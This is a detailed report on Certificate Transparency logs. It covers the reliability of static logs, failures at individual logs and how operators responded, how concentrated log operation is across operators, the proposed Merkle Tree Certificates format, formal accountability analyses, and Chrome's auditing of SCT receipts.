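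A static log can still have the old weakness if its operator chooses the wrong settings. Google's software for static logs, TesseraCT, has a component that waits for publication before returning a receipt, and Ayer advises operators to leave it switched on.

### Files instead of a database

Ayer's second recommendation is not to store the log's entries in a database. Databases are good at changing and deleting data and at handling varied queries, but a log never changes or deletes an entry, and its readers mostly want all the entries in order. In April 2025, Luke Valenta of Cloudflare counted a week of requests to the company's Nimbus logs and found more than a billion for entries, about 170 million for tree heads, and just over 3,000 for inclusion proofs by hash.

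Static logs store the record in tiles, which are files of 256 items each. A tile holds either certificates or the hashes from one level of the tree. A full tile never needs to change, so an ordinary web server or cloud storage service can deliver it and any cache can keep a copy. To get an inclusion proof, a reader downloads the relevant tiles and computes it from them. Each tile of hashes covers eight levels of the tree, so a proof from a log with 65 million entries, which has 26 levels, usually needs four of them.

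Tiles also prevent the problem Yeti2025 had, in which downloads interfered with submissions. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025), Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare wrote that his monitor was about 100 million entries behind. It was getting 70 entries a second and needed about 120 to keep up. Four days later, DigiCert reported in *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* that downloads were using so much of the database's capacity that new certificates were not reaching the tree. The backlog of unmerged certificates cleared when DigiCert blocked downloads and grew when it allowed them again, so DigiCert could not serve the monitors and meet the merge deadline at the same time.

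A cache of fixed pieces in front of the database relieves much of this. Aaron Gable reported in the same thread that such a cache had cut open database connections at Let's Encrypt's logs by 90 per cent and the time to accept a submission by 80 per cent. By October 2025, three operators had added such caches.

### A lock against two writers

Ayer's remaining recommendation is that log software should withstand configuration mistakes, such as TrustAsia's. While testing, TrustAsia cloned its production system, including the databases, and then connected a test machine to the production cluster by mistake. Some real submissions went through that machine into the test database, and others went into the real one. Al Cutter of Google pointed out that the log software would normally have rejected the test machine because each tree has its own identifier, but the clone had copied the identifier too.

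Sunlight guards against this with a lock, a small record of the latest tree head signed with each key. Every server using that key must share the lock. A server can update the record only if it still contains the head that server last saw. If another server has signed another head in the meantime, the update fails and the server stops. The same check can expose a test log that uses a production key, as Izenpe's did, provided both logs use the same lock. Ayer thinks every log program should have such a lock.

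### A rival's objections

Pierre Barre, a critic of static logs, wrote a competing program called CompactLog. In *CT server benchmarks* (2025), he reported that it was faster than Sunlight. Ayer replied that not losing data mattered more than speed, and he tested CompactLog by forcing a machine to reset immediately after the program had returned a receipt. CompactLog would not start again, and he found no trace of the certificate on the disk, because the program had not waited for the disk to confirm that it had saved the data. Ayer also found that CompactLog stopped answering readers when the disk was full. Barre said that local disks were only for testing and that real deployments would use cloud storage, which handles durability itself.

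CompactLog publishes tiles too, so the interface alone does not make a log safe. The software also has to store the certificate before it signs.

Barre counted 287,364 storage writes when Sunlight logged a million certificates, compared with 12,847 for CompactLog. He argued that sponsorship was hiding the cost from Sunlight's operators, but he did not calculate what the writes cost. Westerbaan replied that the design seemed to save several operators money. Barre also found that Sunlight accepted 32 blank spaces as the secret from which it derives a log's signing key. Within a day, Sunlight's developers changed how it generates and checks the secret. He also complained that Sunlight, supposedly database-free, still needed an SQLite database, which he had to set up by hand.

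### Why Let's Encrypt closed its old logs

Let's Encrypt had already run both kinds of log when it decided to give up the older kind. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, wrote that its logs cost nearly seven figures a year in the cloud, mostly because of the databases. Let's Encrypt had cut its shards from a year to six months to keep them manageable, but each shard still took up 7 to 10 terabytes. One of its test logs had failed when it reached MySQL's limit of 16 tebibytes.

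Readers repeatedly overloaded the databases by trying to download a whole log. Limits on downloads protected the databases but slowed the monitors, which delayed the discovery of false certificates. Aas also cited the merge deadline. Several important logs had missed it, and browsers could stop trusting a log that did. By then Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in all of 2013. It was also paying to store its logs twice, once in the databases and once in a cache. Aas called static logs much more cost-effective but gave no figure.

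Let's Encrypt's old Oak logs stopped accepting certificates in December 2025, according to *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only* (McPherrin, 2025). By then, two static logs, Sycamore and Willow, had become Usable. In January, McPherrin (2026) announced in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* that the 2025 shards of Oak would shut down, and the rest were due to shut down on 28 February 2026.

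### Static logs in operation

Ayer estimates that his recommendations would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. The upper figure matches the number he attributes to early receipts, probable early receipts, databases and fragile configuration. The lower figure matches early receipts and databases alone. The other five failures came from two flipped bits, a deleted database, an operator without enough resources, and an exposed key. The new design does little about a stolen key.

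He favours the design and made his estimate in hindsight, when Chrome had been accepting static logs for only six months. Incidents at static logs are a better test of the design.

One of Cloudflare's static Raio logs, Raio2025h2a, permanently lost some of its tiles on 30 July 2025, the morning after Cloudflare applied to Chrome and Apple and before any browser trusted the logs. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, traced the loss to a recent change in how the software recovered from errors. If a write to storage failed, the log tried to reload its last good state. If the reload also failed, the log continued with a gap in its record, so two brief storage faults in a row were enough to trigger the bug.

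Cloudflare's monitor recorded the missing tiles 47 minutes later but sent no alert. The company heard about them from Google the following day, after Ayer had found them. Cloudflare withdrew its applications, fixed the bug and replaced the log. If browsers had already trusted the original log, they would very probably have had to retire it. Writing the record before signing receipts does not prevent this kind of failure if the program ignores a failed write.

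Ayer then found that some entries in the Raio logs did not include the root certificate they should have led to. Cloudflare was able to rewrite the affected tiles because the tree's hashes do not cover that part of an entry. The repair was harmless, but it shows that an operator can alter this part of a published tile without changing the signed root.

Twig, a static log that Let's Encrypt runs outside its production set, refused submissions for 2 hours and 18 minutes on 20 October 2025 because DynamoDB, the Amazon database service that held its lock, was down in one region. McPherrin (2025), in *Let's Encrypt Twig Outage*, reported that monitors could read the log throughout and that it recovered by itself. The lock can also fail, but when it did, the log stopped signing. Let's Encrypt spreads its production logs over several regions to avoid such outages.

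Tuscolo2025h2, a Sunlight log, had 100 per cent uptime by Google's measurements when it closed in January 2026, but its closure caused a dispute. Valsorda announced in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026) that he had taken the log offline. Chrome still listed it as Usable, and Ayer objected that monitors would raise alarms about a log they could no longer read. Every certificate in it had expired, so no site was at risk, and Valsorda restored read access the same day. Joe DeBlasio of Chrome apologised for not making clear that a log must stay up until Chrome changes its status, which Chrome's staff still did by hand.

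The hardest test so far came in August 2026, when somebody began copying certificates in bulk to Tuscolo2026h2. Submissions rose from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. A day later, at 00:27 UTC on 9 August, the log began rejecting most of them, and it recovered only when staff blocked the sender at 00:56. Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, traced the fault to an SQLite database that Sunlight uses to recognise certificates it has already logged. The database had grown to 22 gigabytes with only 2 megabytes of working memory for its index, so each lookup was slow. The lookups delayed the part of the program that adds batches to the tree, at times by tens of seconds.

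Some CAs waited up to 80 seconds for an answer, and most got an error. However, every certificate with a receipt was in the tree within the 60-second deadline, and monitors could read the log as usual. Other logs running in the same program were unaffected.

A similar flood of copied certificates had hit DigiCert's logs in March 2025, and certificates with valid receipts entered the tree days late or not at all. The comparison is not controlled, since DigiCert's trouble lasted for weeks and had other causes too, but the two cases differ as Ayer's argument predicts. DigiCert's logs had signed receipts for certificates they could not process, whereas Tuscolo signed receipts only for certificates it had finished processing.

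Valsorda's alarm went off within a minute, but his phone had run out of battery and a colleague had to handle the incident alone. Valsorda then gave the database a gigabyte of memory and gave the part that builds the tree priority over lookups. When the bulk submissions resumed the next day at about 225 a second, 99 per cent of batches finished within 50 milliseconds, compared with 484 milliseconds before the outage.

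## Who runs the logs: measurements of concentration

Geomys, a small company of open-source maintainers founded by Filippo Valsorda, runs Tuscolo and kept that log's promises through the flood of August 2026. Most other logs belong to much larger organisations. At the end of his October 2025 talk on Chrome's monitoring, Acer thanked eight operators: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. Chrome and Apple require receipts from two operators in every certificate. How much protection this gives depends on how many of these operators the CAs actually use and how independent the operators are of one another.

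### From one operator to eight

*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) lists the 15 logs whose receipts appeared most often in its measurements, with the month Chrome accepted each one. The oldest two, accepted in June 2014, were both Google's. Chrome accepted DigiCert's first log in January 2015 and logs from Certly, Symantec and Venafi later that year. By the end of 2015, it had accepted seven of the 15 logs. Google ran three of them, and the other four operators ran one each.

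For *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (2020), Korzhitskii and Carlsson wrote a tool that downloaded, every hour from November 2018, the list of root certificates that each known log accepted. On 8 October 2019 the tool covered 57 logs, but only five organisations, all American, ran logs that Chrome or Apple trusted: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt's logs had qualified the day before. Three Chinese organisations, CNNIC, GDCA and SHECA, had lost that trust or never gained it. SHECA's second log had held only two certificates for 21 months.

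Some CAs had fewer than five log operators to choose from. DigiCert's oldest log accepted only a third of the roots that Mozilla trusted, and Google's Icarus log accepted three roots in all. Only one or two operators had logs that accepted certain other roots, and Korzhitskii and Carlsson thought that was too few operators.

All five operators answered a survey that Korzhitskii and Carlsson sent in September 2019. Google and Sectigo said that they accepted every root that Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla trusted, though the researchers found some of these roots missing from both operators' production logs. Cloudflare also added roots when CAs asked, and only DigiCert kept its list by hand. All five operators thought their procedures were secure enough. Yet Cloudflare's logs accepted certificates under the root of DigiNotar, the CA whose break-in had led to Certificate Transparency, and Cloudflare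 did not know why.

None of the five operators has left since. The three additions are TrustAsia, whose logs had signed conflicting tree heads in 2020, and the newcomers Geomys and IPng. The discussion under Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026) suggests that all eight were still running logs in April 2026. Google's and Apple's lists include 84 active logs, or about ten per operator, according to ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*.

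### The concentration index

A count of operators gives the same weight to one that signs half of all receipts and one that signs almost none. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, corrects for this by adding up the squares of the shares:

```
H = s1^2 + s2^2 + ... + sn^2
effective number of operators = 1 / H
```

H is the chance that two receipts picked at random come from the same operator, and 1/H is the effective number of operators. Eight operators with equal shares give H = 0.125 and an effective number of 8. If one operator has 65 per cent and the other seven have 5 per cent each, H is 0.44 and the effective number is 2.3.

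Scheitle and colleagues provide the data for an early calculation. From April 2017 to May 2018 they recorded 26.5 billion outgoing connections from the University of California at Berkeley, about a third of which carried at least one receipt. Of the receipts inside certificates, Google's logs had signed 58.0 per cent, Symantec's 22.1, DigiCert's 13.8 and Venafi's 5.6, with less than 1 per cent for everyone else:

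```
H = 0.580^2 + 0.221^2 + 0.138^2 + 0.056^2 = 0.407
1 / H = 2.5
```

Counting DigiCert and Symantec as one operator lowers the effective number of operators to 2.1. DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business in October 2017, partway through the measurement.

In May 2018, Scheitle and colleagues also scanned the whole internet for certificates. Of those with embedded receipts, 74 per cent had one from Cloudflare's Nimbus 2018 log, 71 per cent from Google's Icarus, 19 per cent from Google's Rocketeer and 13 per cent from a log run by Comodo, now Sectigo. Every other log was below 10 per cent. Counting only these four logs, the effective number of operators is 2.3, almost the same as before, but Cloudflare has taken the place of Symantec and DigiCert.

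The two results differ because the Berkeley data count a certificate on every visit to its site, while the scan counts it once. The scan therefore gives far more weight to CAs that serve many small sites. The largest of these, Let's Encrypt, had begun logging more than two million precertificates a day that March and sent them to very few logs. Nimbus had trouble handling the load, and people discussed removing it from Chrome's list. Scheitle and colleagues urged CAs to spread their certificates more evenly.

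### The "one Google log" rule

Google's share was so high partly because, until 2022, Chrome required every certificate to have one receipt from a Google log and one from another operator's log.

A receipt is only a promise to publish a certificate, and for years Chrome had no routine way to check whether other organisations kept that promise. Google could vouch for its own logs. A Google receipt in every certificate meant that Google had promised to publish it in at least one of those logs, and the second receipt, from another organisation, meant that nobody had to rely on Google alone.

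The drawback was dependence on Google. If every certificate has two receipts and one is always Google's, Google's share is one half, which contributes 0.25 to H before other operators are counted. The effective number therefore stays below 4 no matter how many other operators there are. If all of Google's logs had failed, no CA could have issued certificates that Chrome accepted. Google's log team cited concerns that Google ran too many logs when it proposed, on Chromium's issue tracker, closing four of its older logs to new certificates, one a month from May to August 2019.

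By November 2021, Chrome was checking a sample of the signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) its users received, and these checks found that Cloudflare's Nimbus logs had failed to log certificates as promised. Google could now detect such failures without requiring every certificate to have an SCT from a Google log. It dropped that requirement in 2022 and accepted SCTs from any two log operators.

In the April 2026 discussion, Seo Suchan said that most CAs still seemed to use at least one Google log because of the old rule. Freddy Zhang of Google's CA confirmed that it had not yet updated its submission software to reflect the end of the rule. Rob Stradling wrote that Sectigo used a fixed list of logs, which staff usually changed only when a log was down or having problems.

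### An estimate for 2026

The number of entries in each log is not a reliable measure of current shares, because CAs and others copy certificates from log to log. ctlogs.dev counts 127.4 billion entries for 30.1 billion certificates, or about four entries per certificate. Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* (2026) shows Tuscolo adding 14.5 million entries a day on 1 November, or about 605,000 an hour. This is close to the 610,000 an hour that Cloudflare lists for its own Nimbus 2026, and more than the 428,000 an hour in Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'*. Similar rates do not mean that browsers rely on Geomys as much as on Cloudflare.

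Valsorda's dashboard instead counts the receipts inside newly issued certificates. It showed that only Let's Encrypt spread its certificates evenly over the Usable logs. On 27 March 2026, Let's Encrypt began to prefer static logs, and receipts shifted towards its own logs and those of Geomys and IPng. Other CAs mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Sectigo used Google's Argon and its own Tiger, DigiCert used Google's logs and its own, and GoDaddy used Argon, DigiCert's two log families and Cloudflare's Nimbus.

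A rough index also needs each CA's weight. Thomson (2026) took these weights from Cloudflare's public data in *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026*, written for the data company TechnologyChecker.io. Let's Encrypt accounted for 50.9 per cent of all certificate records from July to September 2026, but only 15.5 per cent of the precertificate records in September. The gap comes largely from which records Cloudflare's monitor collects, so the two figures serve here as a high and a low estimate.

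The other assumptions are simple. Every certificate has two receipts. Let's Encrypt takes one from a static log, split equally among itself, Geomys and IPng, and one from an RFC 6962 log, split equally among the other five operators, because Apple still required an RFC 6962 receipt in April. All other CAs take half their receipts from Google and a quarter each from DigiCert and Sectigo. The results, in per cent, stand beside the Berkeley figures:

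| Operator | Berkeley traffic, 2017–18 | 2026 estimate, Let's Encrypt at 50.9% | 2026 estimate, Let's Encrypt at 15.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 58.0 | 29.6 | 43.8 |
| DigiCert | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.7 |
| Sectigo (formerly Comodo) | 0.5 | 17.4 | 22.7 |
| Cloudflare | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| TrustAsia | – | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Let's Encrypt | – | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| Geomys | – | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| IPng | – | 8.5 | 2.6 |
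| Symantec | 22.1 | – | – |
| Venafi | 5.6 | – | – |
| **H** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| **Effective number** | 2.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |

When each certificate has two receipts from different operators, no operator can have more than half of the receipts, so the effective number of operators cannot fall below 2. The possible range is therefore 2 to 8, and the estimates are 3.4 and 5.7. Concentration has probably fallen since 2018, but the drop depends heavily on one CA, Let's Encrypt. If it chose its logs as the other CAs do, the effective number would be 2.7, hardly more than in 2018.

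Google's CA planned to start using static logs in the second half of 2026. Stradling was writing a program, which other CAs could adopt, that would choose among all Usable logs for each certificate. Either change would raise the number.

### More operators, more pairs

The index measures where honest CAs send their certificates. Someone hiding a false certificate can instead choose the two operators that are easiest to corrupt, however few certificates they normally handle.

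A longer list gives an attacker more pairs of operators to try. If each operator independently had a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that at least two were corrupt would be 0.7 per cent with three operators on the list and 5.7 per cent with eight. Adding operators protects sites against failures but weakens this safeguard against hidden certificates, unless browsers have some other way to catch a log that hides entries.

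The index also does not measure whether the remaining operators could take over from a failed one. No single log holds close to all of its eligible certificates, which Cloudflare (2025) defines as those from a trusted CA that expire in the log's period. Nimbus 2026 contained 61 per cent of its eligible certificates, and Sectigo's Tiger2026h2 contained 54 per cent.

### Overlapping roles

Logs exist to expose CAs' mistakes, but Google, Let's Encrypt, DigiCert, Sectigo and TrustAsia both run logs and issue certificates as CAs. Cloudflare has also begun to appear as an issuer. Its data include certificates for example.org from an issuing CA in the company's name. Geomys and IPng are the only log operators that issue no certificates. By Thomson's figures, Let's Encrypt, Google, Sectigo and DigiCert together accounted for 77 per cent of certificate records in the third quarter of 2026.

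The two-operator rule lets a CA be one of the two operators by using its own log. With the choices Valsorda describes, a Sectigo certificate has one receipt from Sectigo and one from Google, and a DigiCert certificate often has one from DigiCert and one from Google. In each case Google is the only operator independent of the CA. To hide a certificate, Sectigo would need the help of only one other organisation.

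Google has more roles than any other organisation. It makes Chrome, keeps the list of logs that Firefox and Edge also use, runs logs, runs a CA, writes log software and audits receipts. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal study, describes an "inherent tendency for centralization" in the auditing and suggests that policy should counteract it. Chrome's users lose little by relying on Google's logs, since they already rely on Google for the browser that checks the receipts. Users of Firefox and Safari, who have not chosen Google's browser, have to trust Google as an additional organisation.

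The small operators are less independent than their ownership suggests. IPng Networks says Antonis Chariton, Jeroen Massar and Pim van Pelt run its logs. Its *Certificate Transparency - Part 3 - Operations* (2025) describes setting up two test logs and two production logs. Of the production logs, Gouda runs on Sunlight, whose development Let's Encrypt sponsored, and Halloumi runs on Google's TesseraCT. Neither Geomys nor IPng needs permission from Let's Encrypt to run a log, but Let's Encrypt paid for much of their software and, as of April 2026, supplied most of the certificates that carried their receipts.

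Logs with separate operators can still fail together if they run the same software. IPng reported that a bug in TesseraCT put wrong data in one of IPng's shards, which it retired in September 2025. A similar bug in Sunlight could damage logs at Let's Encrypt, Geomys and IPng at the same time. In *Static CT Logs*, Vasily (2026) asked whether any log that browsers accepted used a third program. Cloudflare's was the obvious candidate, but Luke Valenta replied that Chrome had moved Cloudflare's static logs to Rejected because of intermittent outages that the company had not yet explained. Apple's requirement for a receipt from an RFC 6962 log gave some protection because it forced CAs to include a log that ran different software.

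Hosting varies among operators. Cloudflare built its static logs on its own Workers platform, Sectigo has run logs on servers in Manchester, and Let's Encrypt has used Amazon's cloud. Geomys's published configuration shows one Sunlight server with the data in a local directory. A failure of that machine could take all of Geomys's shards offline at once, but it would not affect other operators' shards.

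### Whether running a log takes a large organisation

Those who want more operators can point to what happened when CAs relied on too few. Let's Encrypt's sudden load strained Nimbus in 2018, and DigiCert's log retirements in 2025 left many certificates with only one log in good standing. A CA that always uses the same two logs also risks losing all its certificates at once. In Gable's example, browsers retire two of eight logs. A CA that picks a random pair for each certificate then loses one certificate in 28 on average. A CA with a fixed pair has the same average loss, but it has a 1 in 28 chance of losing every certificate and otherwise loses none.

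Rate limits can also make large operators' logs hard to read. In October 2025, Le Bihan reported in *Rate Limiting Issues with DigiCert CT Logs* that DigiCert allowed him 0.15 to 0.18 requests a second. DigiCert's Wyvern 2026h1 log was growing by about 2,700 entries a minute, and each request returned at most 256, so he needed 0.174 requests a second to keep up. Once he fell behind, he could not catch up.

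John Schanck, who works on Mozilla's system for telling Firefox about revoked certificates, had similar trouble with logs at DigiCert, Google and TrustAsia. In the April 2026 discussion he wrote that certificates with receipts only from those logs entered the system slowly, if at all. He found static logs much easier to follow.

The first argument for the opposing view is reliability. Donahue, in *A tour through Merkle Town, Cloudflare's Certificate Transparency dashboard*, argued before Chrome's 2018 deadline that browsers could not practically require logging unless CAs had reliable logs. Two small operators did prove unreliable, Certly in 2016 and GDCA in August 2018. Ayer, commenting on *Running a Certificate Transparency log*, said some operators spent upwards of $100,000 a year on the older kind of log, and thought this was one reason few organisations would run one.

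Static logs have weakened the cost argument. In June 2025, Joe DeBlasio wrote in *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (2025) that Chrome had received applications for static logs from only one operator, and he still called such logs unproven. Ten months later, Valsorda's *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (2026) reported that Tuscolo needed two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory, 260 gigabytes of disk and about 250 megabits a second of bandwidth. A laptop exceeds all of these except the bandwidth, which comes to about 81 terabytes a month. That is affordable on a flat-rate line but expensive from a cloud provider that charges by the gigabyte. Tuscolo's disk use had risen to 1.22 tebibytes by November.

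Size has not guaranteed reliability either. Cloudflare, one of the largest network companies, could not keep its static logs on Chrome's list, while the smaller operators Geomys and IPng kept theirs there. DigiCert had the money for larger databases in 2025 but did not notice in time that it needed them.

The stronger argument for large operators is now staffing. One person handled Tuscolo's outage in August 2026 alone, and IPng has three named operators. An organisation that small can run the machines cheaply, but an illness or a change of job could leave nobody to run them, and browsers cannot require volunteers to stay.

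### Merkle Tree Certificates

The planned post-quantum format would move the logs from today's operators to the CAs. At present, a CA signs a certificate and asks other organisations for receipts. Under the draft for Merkle Tree Certificates, on which engineers are working at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, the CA keeps a log of its own:

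1. The CA adds each new certificate to its Merkle tree and signs the result.
2. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that the CA has only added entries since the last version, and sign it too. A cosigner may also keep a full copy.
3. The site receives its certificate with an inclusion proof and the signatures. If a browser has already downloaded the relevant hash from the tree, the proof is enough and the site can leave the signatures out.

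A browser would reject a certificate that was not in the tree, so a log could no longer issue a receipt and then lose the certificate, which is the most common fatal failure in Ayer's list. An inclusion proof is also much smaller than two receipts with post-quantum signatures would be.

Concentration among log operators would then match concentration among CAs. Thomson puts the CAs' shares for the third quarter of 2026 at 50.9 per cent for Let's Encrypt, 15.7 for Google, 10.7 for Amazon, 7.2 for GoDaddy, 6.7 for Sectigo and 3.7 for DigiCert, which gives an effective number of about 3.3. Amazon and GoDaddy are not among the eight log operators, so they would have to start running logs or pay someone else to do it.

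The CA has the most reason to hide a false certificate, and it would also keep the record of it. Outside scrutiny would depend on the cosigners and on whether browsers require them to be independent of the CA. Browsers do not currently require this of log operators.

Checking that a tree has only grown takes a short proof and one signature, so even a three-person organisation could do it for many CAs. But a cosigner that keeps no copy cannot show anyone the entries if the CA loses or refuses to serve them. Keeping full copies is much closer to what log operators do today, and judging by Geomys's figures, a small organisation could probably afford that too. Until sites have switched to the new format, browsers will need the eight existing operators as well.

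## How far a log operator has to be trusted: formal analyses and receipt checks

A false certificate can stay hidden today if two dishonest log operators help its holder. Operators could cheat in five main ways, and some leave much better evidence than others.

| What the operator does | What would expose it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Issues a receipt and never adds the certificate | The receipt, together with an STH signed after the deadline for a tree that lacks the certificate | Whoever received the certificate, often only the victim's browser |
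| Shows different records to different people | Two STHs that no append-only record can satisfy | People who received different versions and compare them |
| Backdates a receipt | An STH signed more than one MMD after the claimed date, for a tree that lacks the certificate | Any monitor that keeps old STHs, if the certificate later appears in the log |
| Refuses submissions | The submitter's own records and uptime figures | CAs and browser makers |
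| Withholds entries | An STH that covers the entries, and failed attempts to download them | Monitors |

Omissions, conflicting records and backdating produce signatures that contradict each other, so anyone who has those signatures can prove the misconduct years later. An operator that refuses a submission or withholds an entry signs nothing, and outsiders can't tell this behavior from an outage.

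Browser makers can submit test certificates to a log and check that they appear. Ristić (2022) pointed out in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* that this works only against honest mistakes, because a dishonest operator can publish every test certificate and omit the one that matters. One safeguard against conflicting records is a witness, an independent party that countersigns a log's STHs after checking that each one extends the last.

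### Why a receipt's date matters

Chrome's treatment of the Indian CA eMudhra depends on logs dating their receipts honestly. On 17 October 2026 a security researcher reported that eight of eMudhra's signing keys had almost no randomness, so anyone could work out the private keys. Google blocked the affected keys that sign website certificates and removed one of eMudhra's root certificates from Chrome. eMudhra announced it would leave the business, but it did not convince Google that only those eight keys were weak.

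Google then announced a cut-off for the remaining root in the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. Chrome rejects a certificate under that root if its earliest receipt is dated after 16 November 2026, and still accepts the others.

The certificate's own issue date would not work for this purpose, because whoever holds the CA's key can write any date there, as WoSign did. A receipt's date comes from a log, which is usually run by a separate organisation.

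The rule uses the earliest receipt, however, so a single log that backdates its receipt can defeat it. If someone signs a certificate with an eMudhra key on 5 December and gets one receipt correctly dated 5 December and another backdated to 10 November, the certificate counts as an old one. A rule based on the latest receipt would fail only if both logs backdated their receipts, but it could break sites that add newer receipts during connection setup.

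If the dishonest operator then adds the certificate to the log's tree, the backdating can be detected. A receipt dated 10 November required the certificate to be in the tree well before 20 November, but the STH from that day covers a tree without it. If the operator never adds the certificate, the log has omitted it. Only backdating by less than the MMD leaves no contradiction. If somebody checks, the cut-off is therefore accurate to within a day for most older logs and a minute for static ones, even when the operator is dishonest.

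### What the formal analyses prove

Besides the result about framing, Hicks reports two others that Chase and Meiklejohn proved about certificate logs. A log cannot show inconsistent versions of its record without being caught, and evidence can show that a log promised to include a certificate and didn't. Both results depend on the right evidence reaching someone who will use it. Hicks also notes that finding a particular certificate in the tree takes a proof as long as the log itself, so a site owner can't ask for a short proof that a log contains no other certificate for the site and has to rely on someone who reads the whole log.

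*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, by Timo Treitz and Robert Künnemann, examines when the evidence does reach somebody. They described the protocol as a set of rules for Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks and for proofs that none exist. Their modelled attacker can read, drop and replay messages on the network it controls, and can take over CAs, logs and monitors, but it cannot break a signature or a hash function. A log that the attacker controls can keep several versions of its record and show each party a different one, but it cannot forge a proof about any of them.

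A browser in the model accepts a certificate if it has valid signatures and receipts from two different logs. Site owners tell the monitors which certificates are genuine. The model also needs a private channel to each log, because an attacker could otherwise replay an old answer from an honest log and make the log appear to have dropped a certificate.

The security goal is authenticity, which means that a browser accepts a certificate only if the CA has checked that its contents are true. No log can guarantee this, since a CA can always sign something false. Treitz and Künnemann therefore ask for accountable authenticity, which requires that whenever a browser accepts a false certificate, a fixed set of tests identifies every party whose misconduct caused this and no innocent party. If no test finds a culprit, every certificate the tests covered must have been authentic.

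| System | Who must be honest for the tests to identify a guilty CA | Can the tests identify a log that hides an entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates without logs | An outside checker who verifies each certificate with the site's owner | Not applicable |
| Plain CT | The monitor and the logs | No |
| CT with SCT auditing | The monitor | Yes |
| CT with gossip, in which browsers pass STHs to the monitor | The monitor and the logs | Yes |

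Plain CT fails without honest logs because of a simple attack found with Tamarin. A dishonest CA signs a false certificate, two dishonest logs issue receipts for it, and the browser accepts it. When the honest monitor reads the logs, they show it a version without the certificate, so it detects nothing wrong and nobody is blamed.

SCT auditing closes this gap because the browser sends the monitor the certificate and its receipts. These contain the CA's signature on the false certificate and the logs' signed, broken promises to include it. With gossip, the monitor receives only STHs. It can prove that a log has shown two versions, but it can't tell whether a CA did anything wrong because it doesn't have the missing certificate. A dishonest log operator could also cause a false alarm by hiding a legitimate certificate.

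In an earlier, more favourable analysis, Wrótniak and colleagues proved in 2024 that accountability holds for CT, and even for certificates without logs. Treitz and Künnemann explain that this proof uses a weaker definition of accountability, under which a false certificate must always be traceable to some responsible CA. Any signed certificate meets that requirement once somebody has it, but this doesn't help a site owner who never sees the certificate.

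The condition that the logs be honest requires at least seven of the eight operators to be honest, because an attacker can choose which two logs to use.

Even with auditing, a dishonest monitor can receive the false certificate and do nothing. Treitz and Künnemann show that signed receipts from the monitor would expose this, because a site owner who later found the certificate could prove that the monitor had received it. They present this as a demonstration rather than a worked-out proposal.

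### How Chrome checks receipts

In *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, Stark and Thompson (2020) rejected having browsers ask each log for an inclusion proof, because the log would learn which sites each user visits.

Other ways of hiding the request also have drawbacks. In *SoK: SCT Auditing in Certificate Transparency*, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2022) calculated that a browser keeping its own copy of the active logs would need 185.6 gigabytes for the hashes alone. Putting inclusion proofs inside certificates does not fully hide the user's browsing, because each proof refers to one STH. They found that some logs signed a new STH about every second, each covering perhaps tens of new certificates. A browser that later asked the log about that STH would nearly reveal which site the user had visited.

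Chrome sends its queries to Google, which keeps its own copies of the logs. It began in March 2021 with users who had agreed to share browsing data for security purposes, and Treitz and Künnemann still describe auditing as something users opt into. Later in 2021, DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, proposed extending it to everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing, Google's service for warning people about dangerous sites. By October 2023 this was in place, as he confirmed in the thread under Wang (2022), *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*

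With the default settings, a check works like this:

1. Chrome accepts a certificate and picks it for checking with a probability of 1 in 10,000. It remembers the decision, so another visit to the same site doesn't normally bring another draw.
2. It chooses one of the certificate's receipts at random and stops if that receipt is on a list of 1,024 popular ones that Google supplies.
3. It sends Google the first few bits of the hash that the certificate should have in the log. Google returns the hashes it knows that begin with those bits, and Chrome looks for a match.
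4. If there is no match and Google's copy of the log should contain the certificate, Chrome uploads the certificate, the one receipt it chose and the site's name. A copy of Chrome can send at most three such reports, ever.

For users who have chosen Enhanced Protection, Chrome skips the partial lookup and uploads the full details of each certificate it samples. It does no checks in Incognito mode or when Safe Browsing is off.

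The final upload gives up the user's privacy in the most important case, because it reveals which certificate is missing. Meiklejohn and colleagues explain why this is hard to avoid. Browsers could instead send a cryptographic proof that some certificate is missing without showing which one, but then nobody could question the operator about that certificate or tell whether ten reports concerned the same certificate or ten different ones.

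The partial lookup also hides less than Google had intended. Ryan Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT, noticed that Google had treated all sites as equally likely in its analysis, although over 95 per cent of page loads in one study went to the million most popular domains. If Google assumes that a user visited a popular site, it can usually narrow the lookup to about two candidates. DeBlasio acknowledged the oversight in the thread under Lehmkuhl (2024), *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. He still thought the loss of privacy was small, because Chrome checks so rarely and sends no login details, but he agreed that the flaw would rule out more frequent checks.

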